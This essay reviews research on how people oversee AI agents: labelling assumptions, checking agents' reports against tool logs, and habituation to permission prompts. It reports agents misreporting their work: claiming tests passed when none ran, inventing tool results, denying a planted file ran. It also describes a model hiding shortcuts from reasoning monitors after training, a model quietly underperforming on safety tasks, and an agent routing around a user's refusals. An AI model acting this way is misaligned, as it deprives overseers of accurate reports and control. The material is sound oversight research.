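When an assumption is clearly marked, users still have to work out what would change if it were false. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) proposes showing several routes the agent could have taken and the result of each.

They describe a teacher who asks an agent for the price of a class trip to an aquarium. The agent assumes that all the students live in the state and returns the correct price for residents. The teacher confirms the price on the aquarium's website, but has to pay more on arrival because some students live elsewhere. The answer fitted the request as written but not the teacher's situation, so comparing it with its source couldn't have revealed the problem.

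The researchers tested the idea on data analysis, where sensible choices of method can lead to very different results. One question was whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs. The 48 participants, who knew some statistics, gave an estimate, looked at results described as AI-generated, and then gave a new estimate. For one question they saw a single analysis, always the one with the highest or lowest result. For another they saw three or nine analyses side by side, in a grid that showed which choices led to which result.

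The researchers measured how far people moved towards the extreme result with a quantity called *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (displayed result − first estimate)

If the planner first expects demand of 1,000, sees the agent's 1,200 and settles on 1,150, the weight is 150/200 = 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the agent, and a weight of 1 means she adopted its figure.

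Seeing several analyses lowered the weight people gave to the extreme result by 0.28 on average, and their final estimates were closer to the middle of the range. They also spent about 138 seconds longer on the results and found the material more complex. Seeing nine analyses had no clear advantage over seeing three.

People rarely thought of alternatives by themselves. When asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific variable or statistical model to change. One said they would try different approaches but wasn't sure which. A label such as "Assumption: standard statistical model" would have been little help to someone in that position.

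The benefit would probably be smaller in practice, because the single analysis in this experiment was always an extreme one, whereas an agent's own choice will often be nearer the middle. The experiment also had no right answer, so it shows that people relied less on one result but doesn't show that they caught errors.

Human experts also specified the alternative analyses, which an agent called DataVoyager then carried out. An agent working alone would have to come up with the alternatives and could leave out the one that matters. For example, if it never considers where the students live, a map of its options won't include residency.

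### Turning a label into a check

To catch an error, a person has to look at the right item, choose a test that would come out differently if the item were wrong, read the result correctly and act on it. A label on a step in the trace mainly helps people look at the right item. In *Looks Fine to Me*, most of the failures came in choosing the test, after people had already decided to check something.

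This is why labelling steps doesn't by itself lead users to the right check. When the aquarium visitor sees the youth price labelled "Estimate", she has reason to doubt it, but she still has to find the real one. The programmer who sees "Tests passed" still has to work out which tests are missing.

A more helpful label would include the test. For the gym program, it could read "Refunds not tested. Try a charge followed by an equal refund." These labels are harder to write because the writer has to know how the work might fail. If the agent that made the mistake also suggests the test, it may overlook the same problem again.

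Another approach is to let users interact with the evidence. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) built a tool that picks out the web pages behind an agent's answer and reopens them with the agent's searches and filters still in place. If the agent looked for apartments in the wrong city, the user can correct the city on the page and see the new results. An ordinary link might open the website's front page, where the user wouldn't see the mistake.

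Zhang and colleagues had first examined 96 runs by web agents and found that only about a quarter of the steps mattered for checking the answer. The rest included scrolling, loading pages and failed attempts. This supports Magentic-UI users' complaint that traces are too long.

In a test with 14 people, HANSEL reduced the time and perceived effort of tasks that people completed correctly. In a separate test, HANSEL missed about one in seven of the pages that mattered. It also can't reopen a page that the agent never visited.

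Faster checking is valuable even if it isn't more accurate, since people who can check an answer in one minute may do it more often than people who need five. These experiments couldn't measure that benefit because judging the answers was the participants' only task.

### What newer agents may change

Some of these results come from older models. The second Magentic-UI study used GPT-4o and the third used GPT-5, but the paper doesn't name the model used in the first. The study by He and colleagues dates from early 2025. Zhang and colleagues examined runs by o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, which completed only about 40% of the tasks in the tests those runs came from. Waypoint used newer models, and the written descriptions in *Agentic Path Maps* came from Claude Sonnet 5, which is also newer. Dissanayake and colleagues don't name their agent's model, but they planted the defects themselves, so a better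 model wouldn't have changed what people had to find.

Newer agents should make fewer of the simple mistakes seen in the Magentic-UI studies, such as not scrolling down to the relevant part of a page. People would then spend more time checking for each error they find. In the third study, half of the answers were wrong, people caught 13 of 24 errors, and each judgment took a little under four minutes with the combined design. If only two answers in 100 were wrong and people still caught about half of them, someone would spend about six hours reviewing 100 answers to find one error. People might also catch a smaller share of the errors if a run of good answers made them less alert.

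Users would then have little reason to check every answer in low-stakes work, which strengthens the case for marking only the few most likely to be wrong.

Agents will still need to show their assumptions as models improve. An agent that reads every page correctly still can't tell whether a family lives in Washington State unless someone has told it. It can ask, but a long task may involve dozens of such questions, and participants in the first Magentic-UI study wanted the agent to combine its questions into one interruption. When the agent doesn't ask, the user needs to see what it assumed and how a different assumption would change the answer, ideally before it buys the tickets.

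## How far agents' own reports match their actions

A label helps the planner only if it is true, and many of the labels discussed so far depend on the agent's own reports. For example, Waypoint's agent states the basis for each of its assumptions, and the check marks in the last Magentic-UI study came from the agent's reports. Researchers can test such reports by comparing them with the runtime's log of tool calls.

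Suppose the stock agent writes, "I checked current stock, ran the ordering program and confirmed the delivery date." A researcher would split this into three claims and check the log for a call matching each one. The log might contain a stock query and a run of the ordering program, but nothing that could have confirmed a date. The researcher would then label the claim about the date *unsupported*, which is weaker than "false" because the date could be right by luck.

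### What reports leave out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' own reports with their actions in 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of real developers' work with coding agents. The sessions included 355,942 tool calls. Claude Code accounted for 83% of the sessions, OpenCode for 11%, and Codex, Gemini CLI and smaller tools for the rest.

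A language model first split each session's final message into claims, 20,641 in all. About 63% described an action ("edited the config file"), 32% an outcome ("the bug is fixed"), and 5% something the agent had not done. If a claim named a file or a command, simple rules matched it to the first log entry containing that name. A language model judged the claims that the rules couldn't match, slightly more than half.

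On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions in its session. The method makes a low figure almost inevitable because each claim could match only one action, so "updated 12 files" counted as a reference to a single edit. The median session had 59 actions and four claims, which could cover at most 7% of the actions. Many of the actions left out of the reports may also not have mattered to the developer, like most of the steps in the web agents' runs that Zhang and colleagues examined.

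The researchers also tested how much of the log a reader could reconstruct. They gave a model only the report and asked it to list the actions the report implied, sorted into six types such as reading, writing and running commands. They then compared the list with the log:

F1 = 2 × matching actions / (actions on the list + actions in the log)

The average score was 0.20, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe as recovering about a fifth of the "action surface", meaning the number and types of actions. But the score isn't a simple share. A reader who correctly infers four of 59 actions from a report, with no wrong guesses, scores 8/63 ≈ 0.13. The median score was 0.14, so the result mostly reflects how short reports are. The measure also ignores which files the agent changed, so even a perfect score wouldn't guarantee much about a report's accuracy.

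An incomplete report was only a weak sign that the developer would later change or remove the agent's code. In sessions where this happened, reports left out about 1.6 percentage points more of the agent's actions than in other sessions.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also compared the reports with the agents' earlier plans. Agents abandoned about 28% of their planned steps, and the further they departed from the plan, the more their reports resembled the plan rather than the log. The planner, for example, could get a report that mentions a demand forecast because the agent had planned one, even though the agent guessed the number.

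But part of this pattern comes from the formula. The researchers calculated the score by measuring how much of the report's sequence of actions appears, in order, in the plan, and subtracting how much of it appears in the log. If the agent carried out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so the report can't match the plan better than it matches the log. The score can rise above zero only when the agent departs from its plan. The correlation of 0.55 between the agent's departure from the plan and the report's resemblance to it therefore probably overstates the drift.

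### Claims without the action behind them

Claims with no supporting action in the log are a bigger problem than omissions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 claims by hand and found a supporting action for only 36. In most of the others, the agent reported an outcome, but the log did not contain the action that would have produced it. One agent wrote "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running any tests. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared repository, but its log ended with a status check, not a push.

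The researchers chose the 99 claims to test the language model that had judged them, so the claims were not a representative sample. The model failed the test. It had accepted 66 of the 99, and its agreement with the human verdicts was only slightly better than chance. The researchers therefore drew no conclusion from its overall figure of 35% unsupported claims. An interface that used such a model to check an agent's claims would mark many unsupported claims as verified.

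*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a better estimate from the same collection of sessions. One researcher compared 435 reports with the records of the work, and a second verified the results. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%), and 100 of those reports had more than one.

The team also analysed 339 claims that agents admitted were inaccurate or unsupported after users challenged them. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved. Only 13 claims, or 4%, misstated whether or when an action had happened or what it had changed. The true share of these errors may be higher, because users can challenge only what they notice, and they can easily miss an invented test if the code works.

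In many of these cases, the agent had done real work but drew the wrong conclusion from it:

- An agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes and reported "Done", but it had pushed them to the wrong repository.
- Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it was for the previous version.
- A third assured the user that a plugin would start without hanging, after testing it with a stand-in for the real program. It hung as soon as the user tried it.

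A label that only linked each claim to a log entry would have looked convincing in all three cases. To catch the errors, the software would also have had to check that the entry concerned the right repository, the right version and the real program.

Newer models can partly check whether agents' reports match their actions. Yang, He and colleagues built a detector from GPT-6 Astra and their list of typical errors. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful. Given only a one-line request, the same model caught 60%. In one case, the detector flagged an agent that had promised a list that loads as the user scrolls but built one with a "Load more" button.

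### Tools that never ran

Some agents report results from tools they never used. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested 13 models from 2025 and earlier on simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. Depending on the model, 0% to 42.5% of runs ended with an invented tool result. GPT-4o invented a result in none of its 50 runs, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 38.5% of its 200 runs.

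The runtime partly caused this problem by letting a model write a tool request and a final answer in the same message, then accepting the answer without running the tool. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which a commercial model made no tool call. The model's predicted result then appeared as if a tool had returned it. A runtime that stopped the model after each tool request would prevent this particular failure for any model.

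Current models still make subtler false claims. *AgentSWE* (2026) had coding agents build other agents and compared their final reports with the record of their actions. Nine reports contradicted the record, and all nine claimed that the work was complete. In four, the agent vouched for code it had never run in its final form. For instance, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output in both test cases, but the finished file differed from every version it had run.

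None of the 21 reports of failure or partial success contradicted the record. The numbers are small, but software with limited time for checking should probably start with agents' claims of success.

Agents can also wrongly report that something did not happen. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) tested agents in folders containing a planted file that could run in place of the software they meant to use. One agent, running the model GLM-5.3, reported that the file had never run, but independent logs recorded 19 executions.

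### Labels from written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and an interface could base its labels on this text. If the aquarium agent writes, "I can't find the youth price, so I'll assume $25," the interface could mark the price as an estimate even if the final answer doesn't mention the assumption.

Text from the middle of a task can include information that the final report leaves out. In the planted-file experiment, the file ran in 62 trials. The agents mentioned a risk somewhere in their text in 46 of these trials, but mentioned the security issue in only 13 of their final reports.

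Training can make written reasoning less useful for this purpose. One example comes from Google's safety work on its Gemini 4 Argon model, which Dragan and Popa (2026) introduce in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts (ways to score well without doing the task as intended) to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

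During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about the same, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

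An interface that used this model's reasoning to label shortcuts would have missed about one in nine of them at the start of training and more than one in three at the end. Labels for estimates could also become less reliable during training. If a company trained its agent on user ratings, and users gave low ratings to answers containing the word "estimate", the agent might learn to leave out the word and keep guessing.

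An agent's report can also leave out poor effort. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models did worse work on some safety research tasks without disclosing it. The agent's reasoning may not be available either. Only 11.5% of the SWE-chat sessions contained any, and the typical length was 40 characters, too short to explain an estimate.

### Gaps in the log

A log can be incomplete even when the agent's runtime writes it instead of the model. *Hearsay* (2026) checked 395 such logs and found 33 that would mislead a reader, mostly because tool calls were missing. All but two of the 33 came from one program, SWE-agent, so the quality of a log depends a good deal on the software that keeps it.

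The log can also faithfully record a false result. In another experiment, *Hearsay* altered the software so that it reported a failed test as passed, both to the model and in the log. A separate record of the test program's exit codes, the numbers a program returns when it finishes, exposed all 11 runs with a false result and raised no false alarms in 14 normal runs.

A more ordinary problem is the wording of a tool's output. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) examines the code that turns a tool's internal result into text for the model. This text can leave out information from that result, such as whether the tool estimated a value or read it from a record. Suppose the company's stock tool subtracts recent sales from last month's count and returns "450 in stock". The log will correctly show that the tool returned 450, but both the agent and the planner will probably mistake the number for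 a fresh count.

### Checking the application itself

Another approach is to check the application that the agent was supposed to change. Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, describe TaskVM, a prototype for agents that operate ordinary apps through the screen. It keeps three sets of facts side by side:

- *Desired:* what the user wants to become true, such as an order for 900 units.
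- *Preserved:* what must stay as it is, such as the planner's other open orders.
- *Observed:* what the applications currently show.

A task counts as finished only when the observed facts match both of the other sets. The agent can't declare the task finished itself. A separate verifier, which doesn't see the agent's reasoning, checks new screenshots and requires evidence that the agent made the change. Otherwise, an agent could take credit for an order that already existed.

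The researchers compared TaskVM with two ordinary agents on 36 tasks, running all three on GPT-5.6 Sol. TaskVM met every requirement in 21 tasks, while the other two did so in 18 and 17. The ordinary agents often stopped before a web page had saved their changes, or altered neighbouring fields by mistake. TaskVM's advantage is small for so few tasks, and it took more than twice as long. Its verifier ran on the same model as the agent, so both could misread a screen in the same way.

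In a second study, 37 people supervised recorded agent runs with TaskVM and with a chat interface. They trusted the agent more with TaskVM (5.5 compared with 4.4 on a seven-point scale) and felt better able to correct it. But their interventions succeeded in 18 of 35 scored cases with each interface. They answered 85% of questions about the state of the task correctly with TaskVM and 73% with the chat interface, but the difference was not statistically significant, and only eight people had answered such questions with both. People also felt more confident with Magentic-UI's combined design without clearly performing better.

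Even a correct reading of the screen doesn't always establish what happened. Yang, Pu and colleagues give the example of a booking page that shows a new travel date, which doesn't prove that the airline has processed a refund. The current state can also hide earlier events. In the experiment with the planted file, some agents deleted or overwrote the file's trace, and only the file system's logs still showed that the file had run.

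### Which source can support which label

The table shows what each source could establish about the five kinds of action in the stock example.

| Kind of action | Model's words | Runtime's log | Verified state of the application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Which notes it claims to cover | Whether the agent opened those notes and how much text it received | What the notes contain, but not whether the summary is fair |
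| Estimate | That the number is a guess, if the model admits it | At most, that the number appears in no file or tool result | Nothing until the month's sales are known |
| Validated tool | That the agent claims to have used it | Which program ran, with which inputs and result | Whether the order form contains the program's result |
| Proposed override | The agent's reasons | Which change the agent requested | The planner's current forecast and whether it is still in place |
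| Commitment request | The terms as the agent describes them | The exact order awaiting approval, and her answer | Whether the supplier's system shows the order |

Commitment requests are the easiest to verify, and mistakes in them cost the most. The runtime holds the request until the planner answers, so it can show her the exact quantity and price without relying on the agent's description. Afterwards, the supplier's system can confirm that the order exists. TaskVM's slow checking is easier to justify for a $54,000 purchase than for every step of the work.

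For a validated tool, the log can prove that the ordering program ran, but not that anyone has tested it. The interface would need a fourth source, a company register of which versions have passed which tests. It could then look up the logged version in the register and show "tested for regular products" only if that version had passed the tests for those products.

Estimates are the hardest to confirm from a log, which can record that a tool ran but not that a figure in the agent's prose is an estimate. The 1,200 could be a guess, a sum of numbers in the notes or a figure the planner mentioned earlier. Gurram tried a version of the rule suggested earlier for flagging untraceable numbers, withholding any answer that contained a number missing from the tools' results. With GPT-4o-mini, only 24% of the withheld answers were wrong, compared with 56% of all its answers. The scoring method was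 crude, so these figures are rough, but one clear reason for the poor result is that the rule also reacted to list numbering and parts of dates.

A better rule would ignore such numbers and recognise simple sums. It would still miss a guess that the agent had entered into a tool, because the guess would then appear in the tool's log, as the 1,200 does in the ordering program's. So the interface should label a number "source not found" when the software can't trace it, and "estimate" only when the agent has reported it as one. "Source not found" would be true of a guess whether or not the agent had reported guessing.

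When the sources disagree, the planner needs to see the disagreement. Suppose the agent reports that it placed the order and the log shows a successful call, but the supplier's system has no such order. A status of "done" would be wrong, and "failed" might be too, because the supplier may just be slow to update. From "Sent, but not yet in the supplier's system", she would learn what is known, and she might then avoid ordering another 900 units.

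## Oversight of agents in everyday use

An accurate order form won't protect the planner if she approves it without reading it. Companies that make agents record how often users approve, refuse and interrupt, which provides some evidence of what people do outside experiments. Most of it concerns programmers, whose agents ask permission to run commands, change files or contact other computers. These requests are the closest everyday counterpart to the planner's $54,000 commitment request, because many are for harmless steps but a request to delete a database can look much the same.

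### How often people approve

Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. The two figures may cover different users or requests, so they don't necessarily show a trend.

Users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presented. Plans appear less often than permission requests and describe the work in words, which may make people read them more closely. But users can also reject a plan just to ask for a change, so a rejection doesn't always mean they caught an error.

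Many users avoid permission requests. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let it run some commands without asking them first. Many of these rules covered programs such as Python, which can carry out almost any instruction. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report similar behaviour at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of staff let the company's agent, Codex, run every command beginning with "python" without asking. They also illustrate why people tire of approval requests. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 went beyond the restricted area where Codex could work freely, and each would have interrupted the user for approval. When a second agent reviewed those 720 instead,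 only three reached a person.

### What changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping.

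Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring, in which users stop approving every step and learn when to intervene. A less reassuring reading is that users tire of approval requests, turn them off, and then react only to obvious problems.

The rise in interruptions is consistent with both readings. Users who turn off approval requests can no longer refuse a bad step when the agent asks, so they can stop it only by interrupting. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Users who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to keep using it, and they may have been more trusting from the start.

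Anthropic's own model classified users' reasons for interrupting in a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, users already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. If the same mix holds for experienced users, they interrupt to correct the agent or add context in only about three turns in 100.

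Claude Code also stops to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than users interrupt it. In about 35% of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation. This oversight depends on the agent recognising that it needs a decision. If the stock agent assumes that the large customer will double its order, it won't ask the planner about it, and the usage records won't show that a question was missing.

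### Why the approval rate can't settle it

Suppose two planners each receive 1,000 requests, 20 of which are wrong. One reads them carefully and the other refuses a few at random.

| | Careful planner | Careless planner |
|---|---|---|
| Requests approved | 970 of 1,000 | 970 of 1,000 |
| Wrong requests refused | 18 of 20 | About 1 of 20 |
| Right requests refused | 12 of 980 | About 29 of 980 |

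Both have an approval rate of 97%. To tell them apart, someone has to find out which requests were wrong, for example by having experts judge a random sample without seeing the planners' answers. Researchers could then follow the same users over time. If people learn to step in where it matters, they should refuse fewer right requests but still catch the wrong ones, whereas if they stop reading, they will refuse fewer of both. Records of how long people looked at each request and what they opened before answering would help explain the result.

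Anthropic ran a partial version of this test with 1,053 paid testers on a coding job. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

This is the strongest evidence that people stop reading, though it has several gaps. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer would. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous request at random, or how often testers refused harmless commands. Without that refusal rate, it's unclear whether testers became worse at telling harmless commands from dangerous ones or just more inclined to approve everything. The decline also happened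 within a session, so people may still learn over months.

Anthropic used the result to support a change to its product, in which a model rather than the user reviews the agent's actions. The model blocked 89% of the same commands, including 137 of the 143 that people caught. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a more cautious assessment of an earlier version, which missed 17% of 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped. It calls the switch "arguably a regression" for anyone who checks every action carefully.

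Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review. The difference may have other causes, because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm. Still, the harmful actions in sessions with manual approval suggest that a person's approval doesn't guarantee that an action is right.

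### Reviewers who approve more and comment less

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used records covering months instead of hours to study 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which can usually be added once a reviewer approves it.

The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments on the code, averaging 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews and 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of human-written changes to the same projects fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general.

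Yu and colleagues think the drop in comments points to habituation, because reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely. But reviewers often comment on things they want changed, so better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. The code may have improved, since all four agents they compared received updates during 2025.

The median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but this includes time in the queue, so it doesn't show how long reviewers spent reading. The researchers acknowledge that they have no measure of code quality over time. Counting the defects later found in approved changes would help. If reviewers approved more changes and the defect rate stayed flat, their growing trust was probably justified.

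### Why a repeated prompt loses attention

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring without consequence. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *Let the Agent Do It?* that earlier research on security warnings found this effect. If the planner reads 50 similar requests and finds nothing wrong, reading them has only delayed her work. She may start to click as soon as she recognises the box, before she has read the new request.

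Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, a third said they had become less careful with requests over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but said "I stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another said he almost stopped reviewing when he had three hours to deliver something, much as airline crews drop their mode call-outs when they are busy.

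According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products show only a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains, which even a careful reader can't see from the prompt.

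Varying the prompt with the risk would be more useful than giving every request an unusual design. For example, an order the planner can't cancel could look different from one she can. Research on browser warnings, which Salerno and colleagues also cite, shows that presentation affects how people respond, so a new layout might make her look again. She might still not act on what she saw, like the pilots who looked at a false mode label and said nothing, and she would probably get used to unusual designs if every routine request had one. In the survey, 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. People may therefore make good use of prompts that differ by risk, although these answers are self-reported.

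*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model reviewed the actions. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

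The rules cut prompts from 18 to an average of 10.9, but people with rules stopped fewer unwanted actions. Judging by the published figures, they blocked about 40%, compared with about 60% for people who decided on every action and 54% for the model. The rules also didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time spent setting them.

Participants approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through when prompted, and the other 15 ran automatically. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which sent those decisions back to them. Having set rules may have made them feel protected, but the three designs differed in several ways, so the study can't identify the cause. A single simulated day also can't show whether fewer prompts preserve attention over weeks.

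The people in Yan's study who decided on every action did far better than Anthropic's testers, who caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Yan's prompts described actions in ordinary language, and more than a third of the actions were unwanted, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones. The wording of the prompts and the frequency of unwanted actions probably both matter, but no study has separated their effects.

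Users would see far fewer prompts if agents asked for approval only before actions that can't be undone. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents using Anthropic's models, Anthropic classified 0.8% as apparently irreversible. The model it used to classify them judged each action on its own, so it may have missed harm that builds up over several steps. The other actions would still need some protection, such as a spending limit or an undo button.

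### What developers say they do

Approving requests is only a small part of how developers describe overseeing an agent. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. Most used agents daily. They described four kinds of work:

- *Configuring* the agent before giving it a task, for instance by listing things it must never delete. Some put a lot of effort into this, while others kept the default settings.
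- *Planning together*, by revising the agent's plan, splitting the job into small pieces or writing part of the code as an example. Developers did this partly to have less to review later.
- *Monitoring* the agent as it works. They rarely did this, and most never made a point of reading its reasoning.
- *Reviewing afterwards*, which they discussed most. They compared versions of the code, ran tests or asked another model to check the result.

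When developers did notice trouble during a task, they often relied on improvised cues, such as an unusually long run or a conversation with too many turns. One had learned that after 30 minutes to an hour, the agent "starts doing random things". These cues take no effort, but they won't reveal an agent that makes a wrong change quickly. A status indicator could at least make elapsed time easier to use as a cue by displaying it and comparing it with similar tasks.

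The developers also took shortcuts when reviewing. They treated the agent's plan as an account of what it had done, and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed the agent's output and tended to trust it in fields they didn't know. One developer was more confident when two different agents agreed. The experiments on error-finding give reason to doubt the first two shortcuts, since plausible plans and passing tests both left people trusting incorrect work.

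One developer said he read and approved every line of serious work, while another let an agent "run wild" on prototypes. Dhanorkar and colleagues see shortcuts in oversight as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more output than anyone can read.

Their participants mostly gave agents small tasks, which may be why they seldom watched the agents work. The later survey by Salerno and colleagues found that 69% of respondents interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary, and 40% sometimes let them run with little monitoring. The two studies' questions differed too much to show whether oversight changed between 2025 and 2026.

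These answers also may not reflect how people behave. In the same survey, 70% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 48% said they read the requests carefully.

One interviewee described a problem that wouldn't show up in approval counts. After he refused several requests from Codex, it stopped asking and continued another way, and he couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limits he had set. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users distinguish between refusing an action and ruling out a whole approach. If the planner refuses to order 900 units from one supplier, the agent shouldn't be free to order them from another.

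### Regret after a good result

The students in *Assistant or Actor?* trusted the agent's advice more than its email to a professor. They also described what Pochampally and colleagues call *delegation regret*, in which a user accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without permission.

All 20 students named the lack of a confirmation step as the riskiest part of the email task, and 18 wanted a preview. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have paused before sending because he might have wanted to add or remove something.

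Students also felt regret over a much smaller matter. Eight were surprised to find that the agent had saved a file when it planned a schedule, though they had no complaint about the schedule itself. A line such as "Created schedule file" might have been enough, without asking for approval.

The email task also had the lowest success rating, 3.70 out of 5 against at least 4.30 for every other task, so some of the discomfort may have been about the quality of the email. The students were new to this kind of agent, and the version they used sent emails without first showing them to the students, so they were partly reacting to that particular design.

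Pochampally and colleagues sketch an interface with three areas to separate advice from execution. The first lists what the agent has read and any easily reversible actions it has taken. The second shows the steps it intends to take and highlights the one that will have an effect outside the user's control. The third holds that step, with a preview, until the user authorises it, and short tags explain why it needs approval. Users can also set how much freedom the agent has for each type of action.

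On the planner's screen, the agent's comparison of the two forecasts would appear as text, and the purchase as an unsent order form with the supplier, price and cancellation deadline. This would distinguish the analysis from the commitment much more clearly than a paragraph containing both, but nobody has tested whether it reduces regret or helps people catch mistakes. Yan's results also suggest that many people would set every type of action to "ask".

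### What people want and what helps them check

The students strongly wanted the agent to ask before sending an email, while Claude Code's users approve nearly all of its requests. These findings are compatible because a developer answering the fiftieth request of the day may just want to continue, unlike a student with a real decision to make about one email to a professor.

These studies show that users who want to be asked don't always use the question well. Yan's participants preferred "ask" but then approved most of the unwanted actions. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 58% wanted permanent records of what the agent had done, but 42% said they sometimes skipped its reasoning or stopped reading it early because of lack of time, fatigue or too much information. Similarly, users of Magentic-UI liked seeing the agent's assumptions, but the design that combined them with the full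 trace didn't help people catch more errors.

Users' preferences are still a good reason for an agent to ask before some actions. The planner may refuse a correctly calculated order because she dislikes the supplier or wants to keep cash for another product. Her refusal wouldn't be counted as catching an error, but the decision is hers, and a preview that lets her make it has some value even if it doesn't improve her checking. To test whether the preview also helps her notice mistakes, such as an order for cartons instead of single units, designers need to use orders they know are wrong.

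The difference matters most when software learns from past approvals. An agent that has had 20 orders approved in a row might offer to place the next one without asking. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference, since people may approve out of habit or to meet a deadline. The planner may have approved half of those orders without reading them. Before making the offer, the software should at least check how the orders turned out, including how much of the ordered stock is still in the warehouse.
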